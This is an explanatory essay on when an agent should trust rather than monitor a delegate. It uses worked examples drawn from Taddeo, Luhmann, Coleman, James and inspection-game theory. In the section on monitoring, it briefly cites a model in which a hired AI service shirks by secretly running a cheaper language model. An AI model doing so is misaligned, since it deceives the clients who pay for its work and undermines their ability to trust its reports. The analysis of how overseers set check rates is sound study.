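# Trust as a Substitute for Monitoring Between Agents

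## What does an agent save, and what does it risk, when it trusts instead of monitoring?

Economists and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. When one agent (the trustor) leaves a task to another (the trustee), it has to decide how closely to watch the other's work. In several theories from sociology, philosophy and game theory, trust is the decision to watch less. Trust saves time and money that the trustor would otherwise spend on watching, but it also exposes the trustor to the risk that an unwatched trustee will do the job badly or cheat.

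Suppose a manufacturer uses a program, the buying agent, to order parts. Before the agent orders from a new supplier, someone has to find out whether the company exists, whether its certificates are real and whether it delivers on time. An outside firm offers a second program that vets suppliers and writes a report on each. There are 100 suppliers to vet. Vetting one takes an hour, and checking a finished report takes ten minutes. Leaving aside the firm's fee, the buying agent has four options.

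| Option | Hours the buying agent spends | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the suppliers itself | 100 | Its own mistakes |
| Delegate and check every report | About 17 | Whatever a ten-minute check misses |
| Delegate and check one report in ten, at random | Under 2 | About nine bad reports in ten pass unseen |
| Delegate and never check | 0 | Every bad report passes |

The agent's residual risk is the loss it must still expect after it has picked a row in the table. The hours in the table depend heavily on the invented figure of ten minutes. If the agent could check a report only by vetting the supplier again, checking everything would take as long as never delegating.

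The philosopher Taddeo's 2010 paper *Modelling trust in artificial agents* defines trust in terms of what the trustor saves. It deals with "e-trust" between artificial agents, programs that pursue goals on their own in a shared digital system. Suppose one agent has a goal and another can perform actions that serve it. If the first agent chooses to achieve its goal through the second's actions, and picks the second rationally, because of its trustworthiness, then the first needs less effort and commitment in their dealings. E-trust is this property of their dealings, so it always applies to some other relation, such as purchasing. Taddeo writes A's purchase of a good g from B as P(A, B, g), and a purchase with trust as T(P(A, B, g)). The notation attaches trust to the purchase because, if trust were simply a relation between A and B, a buyer who trusted an eBay seller to send the goods would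 also be trusting that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut.

Trust saves the trustor the effort of performing an action and of supervising the agent that performs it. Taddeo gives an example in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*. Alice tells Bob that the grocery down the road is closed, and Bob neither walks there to check nor asks Alice how she knows. A buying agent that delegates vetting to another agent but checks every report avoids the work of vetting but still has to supervise. It fully avoids both only if it never checks the reports.

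In Taddeo's model, a trustor chooses a trustee by dividing the trustee's successful actions by all the actions it has performed towards a similar goal, then comparing the result with a threshold. A vetting program that got 970 of its last 1,000 reports right would score 0.97. The threshold has a minimum that depends on what the trustor could achieve alone, because no rational agent would rely on another that brought it more risk for the same advantage. The trustee's record may come from work for other clients, so the buying agent can trust a vetting program on their first deal. If there is no record, the two can still do business, but Taddeo would not call it e-trust.

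Taddeo also proposes a measure of e-trust. Let x be the share of its resources that the trustor uses, from 0 to 1. The level of e-trust is then y = (1 − 2x)³. An agent that uses none of its resources has a trust level of 1, one that uses half has a level of 0, and one that uses all of them has a level of −1, which she calls e-distrust. She stipulates the curve, adding the power to represent context and urgency, and allows other odd powers. The formula ranks relations by how much the trustor saves, but does not measure whether the saving was wise.

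The result of trusting instead of monitoring depends on the trustee's trustworthiness, which is how likely it is to do the task as expected when nobody checks. Trust is something the trustor does, sometimes for bad reasons. Taddeo imagines two customers who both leave their bills to the bank. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he would rather not think about bills. Both save the same effort, but only she has grounds for her trust. A trustor can also fail to trust a trustworthy agent, as when a nervous buyer rechecks every report from a scrupulous vetter for years.

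Taddeo counts savings in time and energy. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had earlier described a saving in thought. *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968, starts from the problem that more futures are possible than anyone can prepare for. Luhmann writes that a person without any trust could not even get up in the morning, because anything might happen. Trust lets people "prune the future" to a size they can act on. If the buying agent tried to work through every way an order might fail, from a forged certificate to a strike at the port to a bribe, it would never order a part.

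Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) defines trust more narrowly. People are merely confident that cars will not swerve onto the pavement, since they hardly consider an alternative. Trust requires a choice that one might regret, such as leaving a new babysitter unsupervised in the apartment. It also requires that the possible damage may exceed the advantage sought. Otherwise, he says, the decision is a matter of rational calculation. Taddeo's definition of trust, unlike Luhmann's, includes a buying agent that has calculated how often the vetter fails and finds the losses bearable. Whether an agent that merely stops checking is trusting is a separate dispute, but it saves the same hours and risks the same losses either way.

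### Defection, error and incompetence

Trust is risky because the trustee's interests may differ from the trustor's and because finding out what the trustee did takes time or money. If either were not the case, most of the difficulty would disappear. A vetter that shared all the buyer's interests would still make mistakes but would have no reason to knowingly pass a bad supplier. If checks took no time or money, the buyer would check everything and never need to trust.

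Checking an action can be slow or difficult even when the action is visible. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online order. The buyer sees the parcel arrive, but may need a lot of time to tell whether the goods are genuine. The paper suggests that checking an AI agent might mean simulating the execution of its source code, or working out whether a language model did a task the way its user wanted. The buying agent is in the same position. It receives a report marked "approved", but would have to check separately whether anyone looked at the certificates.

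Suppose an approved supplier turns out to be a fraud. The vetter may have taken a commission from the supplier and approved it anyway, which is defection because the trustee knowingly served itself at the trustor's expense. The vetter may instead have misread a date, which is an honest error. Or it may have no method for recognising forged certificates, which makes it incompetent at that part of the job. The sociologist Bernard Barber, whose scheme Luhmann summarises, similarly distinguished expectations of technical competence from expectations of "fiduciary" duty, the duty to put another's interests before one's own.

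The buyer loses the same money in each case, but monitoring affects the causes differently. A program that cannot spot a forged certificate will miss it whether or not anyone checks its reports, while an owner who takes bribes has every reason to keep the program's reports honest when the client is checking. So a record that the trustor compiled under close supervision is decent evidence of competence and much weaker evidence of honesty. Taddeo's success ratio does not separate the two, so a score of 0.97 may mean thirty scattered mistakes in a thousand reports, or thirty bribes on the largest orders.

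Unchecked reliance can do serious harm even when no agent defects. In her later essay, Taddeo discusses COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, COMPAS had wrongly classed 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The program had nothing to gain from these errors. Taddeo worries about a habit she calls "trust and forget", in which people stop thinking about a technology until something goes badly wrong.

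### Tit-for-Tat and the cost of looking

Game theorists usually study defection through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and each one's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| Player defects | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. If T is 1.5, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −0.5, a player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect for that reason, they get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each if both had cooperated.

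When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what its partner did before. The best-known strategy that does this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or 50 when w is 0.98. Over 50 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, a player that always cooperates collects 50, while one that always defects collects 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

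A Tit-for-Tat player has to know its partner's last move in order to copy it. The usual model assumes that players get this information for free. Perret and colleagues instead subtract a check cost c (they write it as ε) from a Tit-for-Tat player's payoff in every round. Two Tit-for-Tat players who cooperate throughout then each earn R − c per round, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. With R = 1 and c = 0.25, a value that Perret and colleagues use in much of their analysis, each gets 0.75 per round instead of 1. Over 50 rounds, each loses 12.5 to checking a partner who always cooperates.

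Among reliable partners, an unconditional cooperator does better than an agent that checks. Paired with a Tit-for-Tat player, it earns the full 1 per round, while the Tit-for-Tat player, which checks, earns 0.75. In return for the lower payoff, the checker is protected against a partner that would defect. This is a simple version of the buying agent's problem. An obvious way to save is to check every round at first and only occasionally once the partner has a good record, although this gives a dishonest partner a reason to cooperate until the checks become less frequent.

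Tit-for-Tat also can't distinguish deliberate defection from error, because it responds only to the partner's last move. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, each retaliation prompts another, and the players can lose many rounds of cooperation. A player that spends resources on checking its partner's move learns that the partner defected, but not why.

### Trust apart from cooperation

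If trusting a partner means choosing to check its moves less, trust is different from cooperation, which is choosing not to defect. A Tit-for-Tat player whose partner always cooperates will cooperate in every round, but it doesn't trust its partner, because it still checks every move. A player can also defect without checking its partner's moves. A high rate of cooperation in a group is therefore weak evidence of how much its members trust each other, since they may all be monitoring closely.

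Perret and colleagues complain that much game-theoretic work in economics and computer science takes cooperative moves as the sign of trust, and so confuses cooperation with trust, which is one of its causes. The objection is a good one, because if trust is just cooperation, the popular claim that trust increases cooperation cannot be false, and no experiment can test it.

Another tradition defines trust by the trustor's mental states. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes trust as a structure of beliefs and goals that requires the trustor to have a theory of the trustee's mind. This definition clearly distinguishes trust from cooperation, but it makes trust hard to measure. Perret and colleagues point out that an observer may be unable to read the internal states of a language model or a person. An observer can, however, count the trustor's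 checks without settling what the trustor believes.

The one-shot trust game, the standard laboratory instrument, doesn't measure how often one player checks on the other. Its standard version comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two anonymous strangers receive $10 each. The first can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever is sent. The second can then return any amount or nothing. A selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. According to EconPort's teaching summary of the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of 32 first players sent money. The average sent across all 32 was $5.16, and sending left them about 50 cents worse off on average.

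Those senders certainly took a risk, but they did not reduce their monitoring, because the game allowed none. Berg and colleagues deliberately excluded repeated play, contracts and threats of punishment. The first player cannot check on the second and has no later move in which to use what a check revealed, so there is no monitoring whether the first player sends nothing or all $10.

The amount a player sends in the trust game is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because it can also reflect generosity and how willing the player is to risk betrayal. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment by Cox in which some senders knew that the recipient could not return anything. They still sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game, so a good part of what looks like trust may be generosity. Bohnet and Zeckhauser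 compared a bet on a person with an otherwise equivalent lottery. Players demanded better odds when a person could let them down, which suggests that they minded being betrayed as well as losing the money.

Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, came closer to measuring trust and cooperation separately. In their variant of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players decide how much to depend on a partner as well as whether to cooperate. Across six studies, average cooperation sometimes reached about 95 percent. But trust in this design still means making oneself vulnerable to the partner, and players don't have to pay to learn what the partner did.

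Perret and colleagues propose that, in each round of a repeated game, the experimenter offer to sell a player information about the partner's last move and count how often the player declines. For the buying agent, the equivalent measure is the share of vetting reports it accepts without checking.

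## When is trusting cheaper than checking in a single delegation?

The share of reports that a buying agent accepts unchecked measures how much it trusts, but not whether it is right to. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay in a yearbook for 1981/82, treats the decision to trust as a bet. Let P be the chance that the trustee is trustworthy, G the trustor's gain if it is, and L the trustor's loss if it isn't. A trustor that neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when

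P / (1 − P) > L / G

which is the same as saying that the expected gain, P × G, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − P) × L.

Coleman's main example comes from the London merchant bank Hambros. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing signed. Hambros could lose £200,000 and could gain the shipowner's future business, which is harder to value. If that business was worth £10,000 (an invented figure), L/G was 20 and the manager had to think repayment at least 95 percent likely. If it was worth only £2,000, he had to think repayment at least 99 percent likely. Coleman says that trustors look for information to move their estimate of P well clear of this critical point, in either direction. Another reference is therefore of little use to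 a banker whose estimate is already well above it.

The rule works better as advice than as a description of what people do. Bolle and Kaehler (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, tested whether people trust more often when trusting is more profitable on average. Their meta-study of trust experiments did not confirm this, but their own experiment, which used a wider range of payoffs, did. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust Versus Rationality*, suggest that people trust partly because they think they ought to. The rule can also mislead people when the figures they put into it are wrong. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how network marketing recruiters tell stories that present the drawback of recruiting friends and family as a benefit, which makes joining look rational.

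A larger gap is that Coleman's trustor can only trust or walk away, as Hambros could only lend or refuse. A buying agent that hires someone to vet its suppliers can also pay to check that person's work, and Coleman's rule doesn't cover when it should.

### Monitoring as the alternative to trust

In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, the economist Harvey James (2001) replaced the option of walking away with paid monitoring. Suppose the buying agent hires a firm to vet a batch of suppliers for a fixed fee, w. The work is worth V to the buyer if the firm does all of it and v if it shirks. An AI service might shirk by secretly running a cheaper and weaker language model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) includes this possibility in its model of hired AI agents.

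The buyer can either trust the firm and use whatever it delivers, or monitor it at a cost of c. If the firm shirks, monitoring exposes it with probability d, in which case the buyer pays no fee but gets no usable work. The firm works fully with probability h if the buyer trusts it and with probability m if the buyer monitors. With V = 100, v = 60, w = 40, c = 8 and d = 0.5, the buyer's payoffs are as follows.

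| | Firm works fully | Firm shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer trusts | V − w = 60 | v − w = 20 |
| Buyer monitors | V − w − c = 52 | Exposed: −c = −8. Missed: v − w − c = 12 |

Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the expected value of each choice:

- Trusting: h(V − w) + (1 − h)(v − w), which simplifies to (v − w) + h(V − v)
- Monitoring: m(V − w) + (1 − m)(1 − d)(v − w) − c

Trusting pays when its value is at least as high as that of monitoring. Solving for h gives James's threshold:

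h ≥ m − [c + (1 − m)d(v − w)] / (V − v)

The term in square brackets is the cost of monitoring. It includes the price of the check and the v − w that the buyer gives up each time it exposes a firm whose poor work would still have been worth more than the fee. The denominator is the damage from shirking. The threshold therefore falls as checks get more expensive and rises as shirking gets more harmful.

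If m is 0.95, monitoring is worth 57.5 − c. At c = 8, monitoring is worth 49.5 and the threshold is 0.95 − 8.5/40, or about 0.74. At c = 16, monitoring is worth 41.5 and the threshold drops to about 0.54. The same firm, with an h of 0.7, is therefore monitored when a check costs 8 and trusted when it costs 16.

At h = 0.9 the buyer should trust at either price. It still faces a 10 percent chance of losing the 40 that separates full work from shirked work, a residual risk of 4. Monitoring would lower the expected loss only to 2.5, because a monitored firm still shirks 5 percent of the time, and the buyer then loses 60 if it exposes the firm and 40 if it doesn't. At c = 8 the buyer would be paying 8 to reduce its expected loss by 1.5. At the threshold of h = 0.74, the residual risk of trusting is 10.5, which equals the cost of the check, 8, plus the residual risk of 2.5 that remains after it.

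The same formula explains why offices leave the stationery cupboard open. James observes that managers take few precautions against pilfering even though they expect many employees to steal. If shirking reduces the value of the work only from 100 to 95, the threshold at c = 8 is below zero, so the buyer should trust even a firm that is certain to shirk.

#### Why monitoring has to change behaviour

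James explains the difference between h and m through the agent's choice. Suppose full work costs the firm 35 in effort and shirking costs it 10. A trusted firm saves 25 by shirking, so it stays honest only if it would give up at least 25 to avoid breaking its promise. A monitored firm that shirks also has a 0.5 probability of losing its fee of 40, an expected loss of 20, so it works fully if it would give up as little as 5 to keep its promise. In the worked example, m is 0.95 because one firm in twenty wouldn't give up even 5.

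With these numbers, monitoring is worthwhile only because it deters shirking. If monitoring didn't change the firm's behaviour, m would equal h, and trusting would always be better under the formula. The buyer would pay for the check and then, on finding bad work, throw away something worth 60 to save a fee of 40. Apart from deterrence, catching a shirker is profitable only when the shirked work is worth less than the fee or the buyer can repair it.

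In James's model, the agent knows how likely a check is to expose it, since otherwise the check could not deter it. How often the trustor must check to maintain deterrence is a separate calculation. The model also assumes that monitoring makes agents more honest, but some evidence suggests that it can lower their effort.

Keeping h and m separate lets the buyer calculate the loss from judging a firm's honesty by its record under monitoring. If the firm did the full work 95 percent of the time when monitored, that figure estimates m. A buyer that uses it as h will stop monitoring, since 0.95 is far above the threshold of 0.74. But if half of all such firms would shirk when trusted, trusting is worth only 40 per batch, which is 9.5 less than monitoring.

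James fixes the fee in advance, but the buyer could instead pay by results. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the client pays an AI agent a share of the value of its output, and the agent chooses which language model to run and how much text it generates while working. Usually, the cheaper model becomes worth running at a smaller share than the more capable one does. The agent then switches to the more capable model once its share passes a certain level, provided that the extra quality ever justifies the cost. Even the client's best offer leaves some shirking. If only one model is available and the agent needs at least 4 percent to start work, the client does best to offer 20 percent, and the agent stops at 80 percent of the quality it could reach. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to pairs of openly available language models on two sets of test questions, and simple learning programs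 playing client and agent settled close to the predicted contracts. But the client in this model sees the quality of the output for free, while James's buyer has to pay c to find it out.

### Doing the task oneself

James's rule compares only trusting and monitoring, so an agent that follows it may delegate when doing the task itself would be better. Suppose the buying agent could vet the suppliers itself for a net payoff of 45. Trusting is worth 20 + 40h, which is more than 45 only when h is above 0.625. Monitoring is worth more than 45 only when a check costs less than 12.5.

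| h | Value of trusting | Best option at c = 8 | Best option at c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | Monitor (49.5) | Do it oneself (45) |
| 0.6 | 44 | Monitor (49.5) | Do it oneself (45) |
| 0.7 | 48 | Monitor (49.5) | Trust (48) |
| 0.9 | 56 | Trust (56) | Trust (56) |

At c = 16, monitoring is never the best option, and the buyer should either trust the firm or not delegate. Under James's two-way rule, the buyer would trust a firm with an h of 0.6, because trusting yields 44 and monitoring yields 41.5, but it would end up worse off than if it had done the work itself.

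Coleman's condition gives the same answers if the trustor measures gains and losses against its best alternative. Compared with doing the work itself for 45, the buyer gains 15 from an honest firm and loses 25 to a shirking one, so P must exceed 25/40, or 0.625. Compared with monitoring at c = 8, it gains 10.5 or loses 29.5, so P must exceed about 0.74. Coleman's rule therefore still holds, and James has shown what belongs in G and L when the trustor can pay to check.

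No single level of trustworthiness is enough for every task, either. If the buyer could net 55 instead of 45 by doing the vetting, the firm would need an h of 0.875. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems using a different model, in which a trustor who is unsure of the AI's beliefs and values must either delegate a decision or make it itself. They prove that delegating every possible decision is rational only if the trustor sees the AI's values as almost exactly its own. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement, because the AI's better information can outweigh a moderate difference in values. An investor makes the same trade-off when she hires a better-informed financial adviser who wants fees she would rather not pay.

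In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI without verifying. They find that her best choice jumps from one option to another. In their main example, a correct result gains her 8 and a wrong one loses her 6, a difference of 14. She gets the task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, so handing it over unverified lowers her expected payoff by 10 percent of 14, or 1.4, before counting the effort she saves. If she is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for verification to be worthwhile, she should do every task by hand when that takes 1.3 of effort and hand over every task when it takes 1.5.

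Such a jump matters little to the worker, because she is indifferent at an effort of exactly 1.4. It matters more to her employer, which has 26 at stake on each result and gives her effort only 30 percent weight. When she delegates, the employer loses 2.6 in expected results and saves 0.42 in effort. James's buyer bears the whole loss from its own decision not to check, but an employee who skips a check may bear only a small part of it, so she can rationally trust more than her employer would like.

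### Telling honest agents from shirkers

James was not satisfied with his threshold. Trusting agents who are trustworthy enough seemed to him an obvious rule, and h describes the pool from which the trustor draws its agent, not the particular agent it gets. He wanted to allow for a trustor that monitors an agent from a good pool or trusts one from a bad pool.

He therefore added a second step. The trustor judges the agent's "relative temptation", which is the gap between the incentive to shirk and the strength of the agent's character. A large bribe tempts a scrupulous vetter less than a greedy one, and a greedy vetter may still be safe if nobody is offering bribes. Let r be the chance that the trustor trusts an agent who is in fact honest, and f the chance that it trusts one who will shirk (James writes w for this, which here stands for the fee). As the temptation grows, r falls and f rises.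 James's reliability condition tells the trustor to trust when

r / f ≥ (L / G) × (1 − h) / h

James's inequality is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the buyer looks for a favourable sign, such as an unprompted admission of a past mistake, which honest firms show with probability r and shirking firms with probability f. The odds that a firm is honest start at h/(1 − h), and Bayes' rule multiplies them by r/f when the buyer sees the sign. Under Coleman's condition, the buyer should trust the firm when the new odds are at least L/G, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality.

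Suppose that 60 percent of the firms in a pool are honest when trusted, and that 90 percent of honest firms show the sign but only 30 percent of shirkers do. The sign raises the odds that a firm is honest from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 0.82, so the buyer should trust the firm at c = 8 even though the pool's 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.74. In a pool where 80 percent are honest, a firm that doesn't show the sign has a probability of only about 0.36, and the buyer should monitor it. These are the cases James wanted, and they need only his threshold and an updated probability. Strictly, the buyer should also revise m, because a firm that shows the sign is more likely to behave well under monitoring too. If the sign is equally common among all firms that would shirk when trusted, the threshold in the 60 percent pool rises to about 0.77, which is still below 0.82, so the buyer should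 still trust the firm.

James's version gives different answers because he doesn't measure G and L against the same alternative. His gain is the whole profit from trusting an honest agent, 60. His loss is 89.5, the 40 that shirking costs plus the 49.5 that monitoring would have earned. If the trustor has learned nothing about the agent, r equals f and the condition should reduce to his first threshold, but at c = 8 it gives about 0.60 instead of 0.74. Replacing 60 and 89.5 with the 10.5 and 29.5 from Coleman's rule removes the conflict.

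The trustor can also count temptation twice by mistake. A more tempting task already lowers h, because fewer agents in the pool will resist it. If the trustor lowers r/f for the same reason, it penalises the agent again without new evidence. Only evidence about this agent, or about temptations that the estimate of h left out, should change r/f.

The economist Ronald Heiner developed the reliability condition for a different purpose. According to 荒木 (1990), in *意思決定の信頼性* ("Reliability of Decision Making"), standard decision theory assumes that agents fully understand the information they receive and always choose the best response to it. Heiner dropped that assumption and studied the gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its decision. On that reading, r and f describe the trustor's record as a judge of character, including its mistakes. The condition is then useful to a trustor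 that can't work out a proper probability, because it implies that the trustor should act on a hunch only if its hunches have been good enough for the stakes. But a Bayesian that knows how often its hunches are wrong can treat a hunch as evidence and will get the same answer.

James does add guidance on which evidence to look for, namely what the agent stands to gain and what kind of agent it is. Bayes' rule works with any likelihood ratio but provides no such guidance. Castelfranchi and Falcone make the stronger claim that a single probability hides differences a trustor needs to act on. For example, the buyer might pay to train a firm that lacks skill, but add a contract penalty for one that is unwilling to do the work. This is a good reason to keep the causes of failure separate when choosing precautions, but not an objection to using a single probability once the options and their payoffs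 are fixed.

### Large losses, late checks and repeated dealings

In the worked example, a shirking firm can cost the buyer no more than 40, but a dishonest agent may be able to do far worse. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) points out that a principal who accepts an agent's account of a proposal's value, with no way to verify it, can end up with an arbitrarily bad proposal. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may get into situations the trustor would never have met on its own, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The trustor's own past mistakes are then a poor guide to how much it could lose.

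Suppose one shirked job in a hundred costs the buyer 10,000 instead of 40, because the firm has approved a supplier of dangerous parts. At h = 0.9 this happens once in a thousand trusted jobs, and the value of trusting drops from 56 to about 46. If every successful check prevents the disaster, the value of monitoring at c = 8 drops only from 49.5 to 47, so monitoring becomes the better choice. The buyer could easily miss the danger, because it has about a 90 percent chance of completing a hundred trusted jobs without such a loss. James also assumes that the trustor is indifferent to risk. A buyer that would go bankrupt if it lost 10,000 has reason to monitor even when trusting is worth more on average.

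A check can also come too late. Timing matters little in James's model, where an exposed shirker gets no pay and the trustor loses one job's work. Huang and colleagues assume even less damage, since their worker redoes the task when she finds an error. Neither model covers a leaked password or a part that has already failed in use. If the buyer's check finds the dangerous supplier only after the parts have done their damage, monitoring is worth about 44.5, less than the 46 from trusting and slightly less than the 45 from the buyer doing the work itself. The late check doesn't prevent the disasters it uncovers, though it still deters some shirking.

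James's trustor and agent also deal with each other only once. If they expect to meet again, an honest result now affects how the trustor treats the agent later, and the agent has future fees to lose. That should raise h. Repeated dealings also give checks a value that the one-shot formula omits, because the trustor can use what it learns in many later decisions. At h = 0.7 and c = 16, the buyer should trust rather than monitor on a single job, but over fifty jobs it might do better to pay for some early checks to learn what sort of firm it has hired, provided the firm isn't just behaving well until the checks stop.

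## How often must a trustor still check to keep defection down?

James's buyer either monitors a job or trusts the firm with it, and the firm knows which. A buyer with many jobs can monitor for less by checking only a few, without telling the firm which. The firm must then weigh the gain from an unseen defection against the chance that the buyer will check that job. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s, and researchers have since applied it to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

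### The inspection game

Suppose a bad supplier offers the vetting firm a bribe. In this example, which uses new figures, the firm gains 2 if it passes the supplier and goes unnoticed, and loses 8, mostly in future work, if the buyer's check exposes it. A check costs the buyer 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the firm has defected. Assume for now that a check always exposes a defection before it does any damage. The buyer and the firm each choose without seeing the other's choice.

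| | Firm cooperates | Firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer checks | Buyer −1, firm 0 | Buyer −1, firm −8 |
| Buyer doesn't check | Buyer 0, firm 0 | Buyer −10, firm 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm always cooperates, the buyer does best to stop checking, and then the firm does best to defect. Once the firm always defects, the buyer does best to check everything, which makes cooperating the firm's best choice again. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, both sides choose at random.

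Let p be the buyer's check rate. A firm that defects expects to gain 2(1 − p) − 8p, or 2 − 10p, which is zero when p is 0.2. The firm would always defect if the buyer checked less than 20 percent of jobs, and never if the buyer checked more. Now let q be the share of jobs on which the firm defects. The buyer loses 1 on a job it checks and expects to lose 10q on a job it doesn't, so it is indifferent when q is 0.1. In equilibrium, the buyer checks 20 percent of the time and the firm defects 10 percent of the time. The buyer's expected loss is 1 per job, with 0.2 from checks and 0.8 from defections it misses.

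The firm's payoffs determine how often the buyer checks, and the buyer's payoffs determine how often the firm defects, so a larger penalty for the firm reduces checking but not defection. Suppose an exposed firm loses 18 instead of 8. The check rate that leaves the firm indifferent falls from 20 to 10 percent, but the firm still defects on 10 percent of jobs because the buyer's costs haven't changed. The buyer saves 0.1 on checks but loses another 0.1 through missed defections, so its total cost is still 1. The share of jobs with a successful defection rises from 8 to 9 percent.

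The defection rate falls only if the buyer's payoffs change. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, the firm would defect on 5 percent of jobs instead of 10, because the buyer would find checking worthwhile at a much lower level of suspicion. Raising the bribe from 2 to 4 would increase the check rate to a third but leave defection at 10 percent.

All of this assumes that the buyer checks less often as soon as the penalty rises. If the buyer kept checking 20 percent of jobs out of habit, the heavier penalty would stop defection completely. Field evidence is needed to show how people respond to real audit rates, but the calculation explains why a tougher penalty can leave as much cheating as before.

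### Committing to a check rate

In equilibrium the buyer pays 1 per job because the firm doesn't expect the buyer to keep checking a partner that behaves. The game theorist Michael Maschler saw in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing a check rate and sticking to it. Suppose the buyer commits to checking 21 percent of jobs. A firm that defects now expects a net loss of 0.1 (2 − 2.1), so it cooperates. The buyer then pays 0.21 per job instead of 1, all of it for checks that find nothing.

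At exactly 20 percent the firm is indifferent, and Maschler assumed that it would then do what suited the inspector. A later paper, *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), gives a reason for this assumption. If the firm did anything else at 20 percent, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and get cooperation anyway. The firm's expected payoff is 0 with or without the commitment, so the buyer saves without making the firm worse off.

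Commitment also makes heavy penalties useful again. With a penalty of 18, the buyer needs to check only slightly more than 10 percent of jobs, and its cost falls to about 0.1.

Commitment matters even more when a check comes too late to prevent the damage. A buyer that has already lost 10 gains nothing from paying another 1 to find out why. Without commitment it would never check, so the firm would always defect and the buyer would lose 10 on every job. A buyer committed to late checks on 21 percent of jobs would still pay an average of only 0.21 per job, because the firm cares about the penalty, not the timing of the buyer's loss.

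The promise is hard to keep because, once the firm cooperates, each check wastes money that day and the buyer has a reason to skip it. The firm can't easily tell if the buyer is checking less often than promised, since it sees whether a job was checked but not how likely a check was. Von Stengel proposes picking jobs with a roulette wheel, or any other device whose probabilities both sides can verify. A buying agent could take its job numbers from a public lottery drawn after the reports are in. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) points to other sources of commitment, such as a law that requires inspections. An inspector who watches many firms can also promise to visit a fixed fraction of them in every period.

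A fixed number of checks deters defection much less well than a fixed rate if the trustee can count how many checks are left. Von Stengel extends Dresher's 1962 model to analyse an inspector that has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each visit, and the game ends if a visit catches it defecting. With the payoffs above and one check for three jobs, the buyer in von Stengel's solution uses the check on the first job with probability 1/7, on the second with probability 1/7 and on the third with probability 5/7. The buyer tends to hold the check back because it deters only while it is unused. The firm cooperates until it sees the check and then defects on every remaining job. This produces 3/7 of a defection on average, so the buyer loses about 4.3 on top of the 1 it pays for the check. If the buyer instead checked each job independently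 with probability 21 percent, it would make 0.63 checks on average and suffer no defections, but it would have to be ready to pay for three checks.

### Checks that miss, and checks that accuse the innocent

Real checks sometimes miss a defection. Suppose that, as in James's model, a check exposes a defection only with probability d, and that a missed defection costs the buyer the full 10. A firm that defects then expects 2 − 10pd, so the buyer has to check at a rate of 0.2/d to keep the firm indifferent. Checking a defecting firm averts the loss of 10 only with probability d, so checking is worthwhile for the buyer only when the firm defects at a rate of at least 0.1/d. Both rates double when d falls to one half.

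| Detection probability (d) | Equilibrium check rate | Equilibrium defection rate | Buyer's cost per job | Cost if the buyer can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 | About 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 2 | About 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 4 | About 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The last row differs from the others because once d is below 0.2, the firm profits from defecting even if the buyer checks every job. At 0.15 the buyer still checks every job, since a check that costs 1 prevents an average loss of 1.5, but the checks don't deter the firm. Below 0.1 a check costs more than it saves, so the buyer stops checking. A buyer in this position needs a better check, a heavier penalty or a different firm. With a penalty of 18, for example, the check rate needed at d = 0.5 returns to 20 percent.

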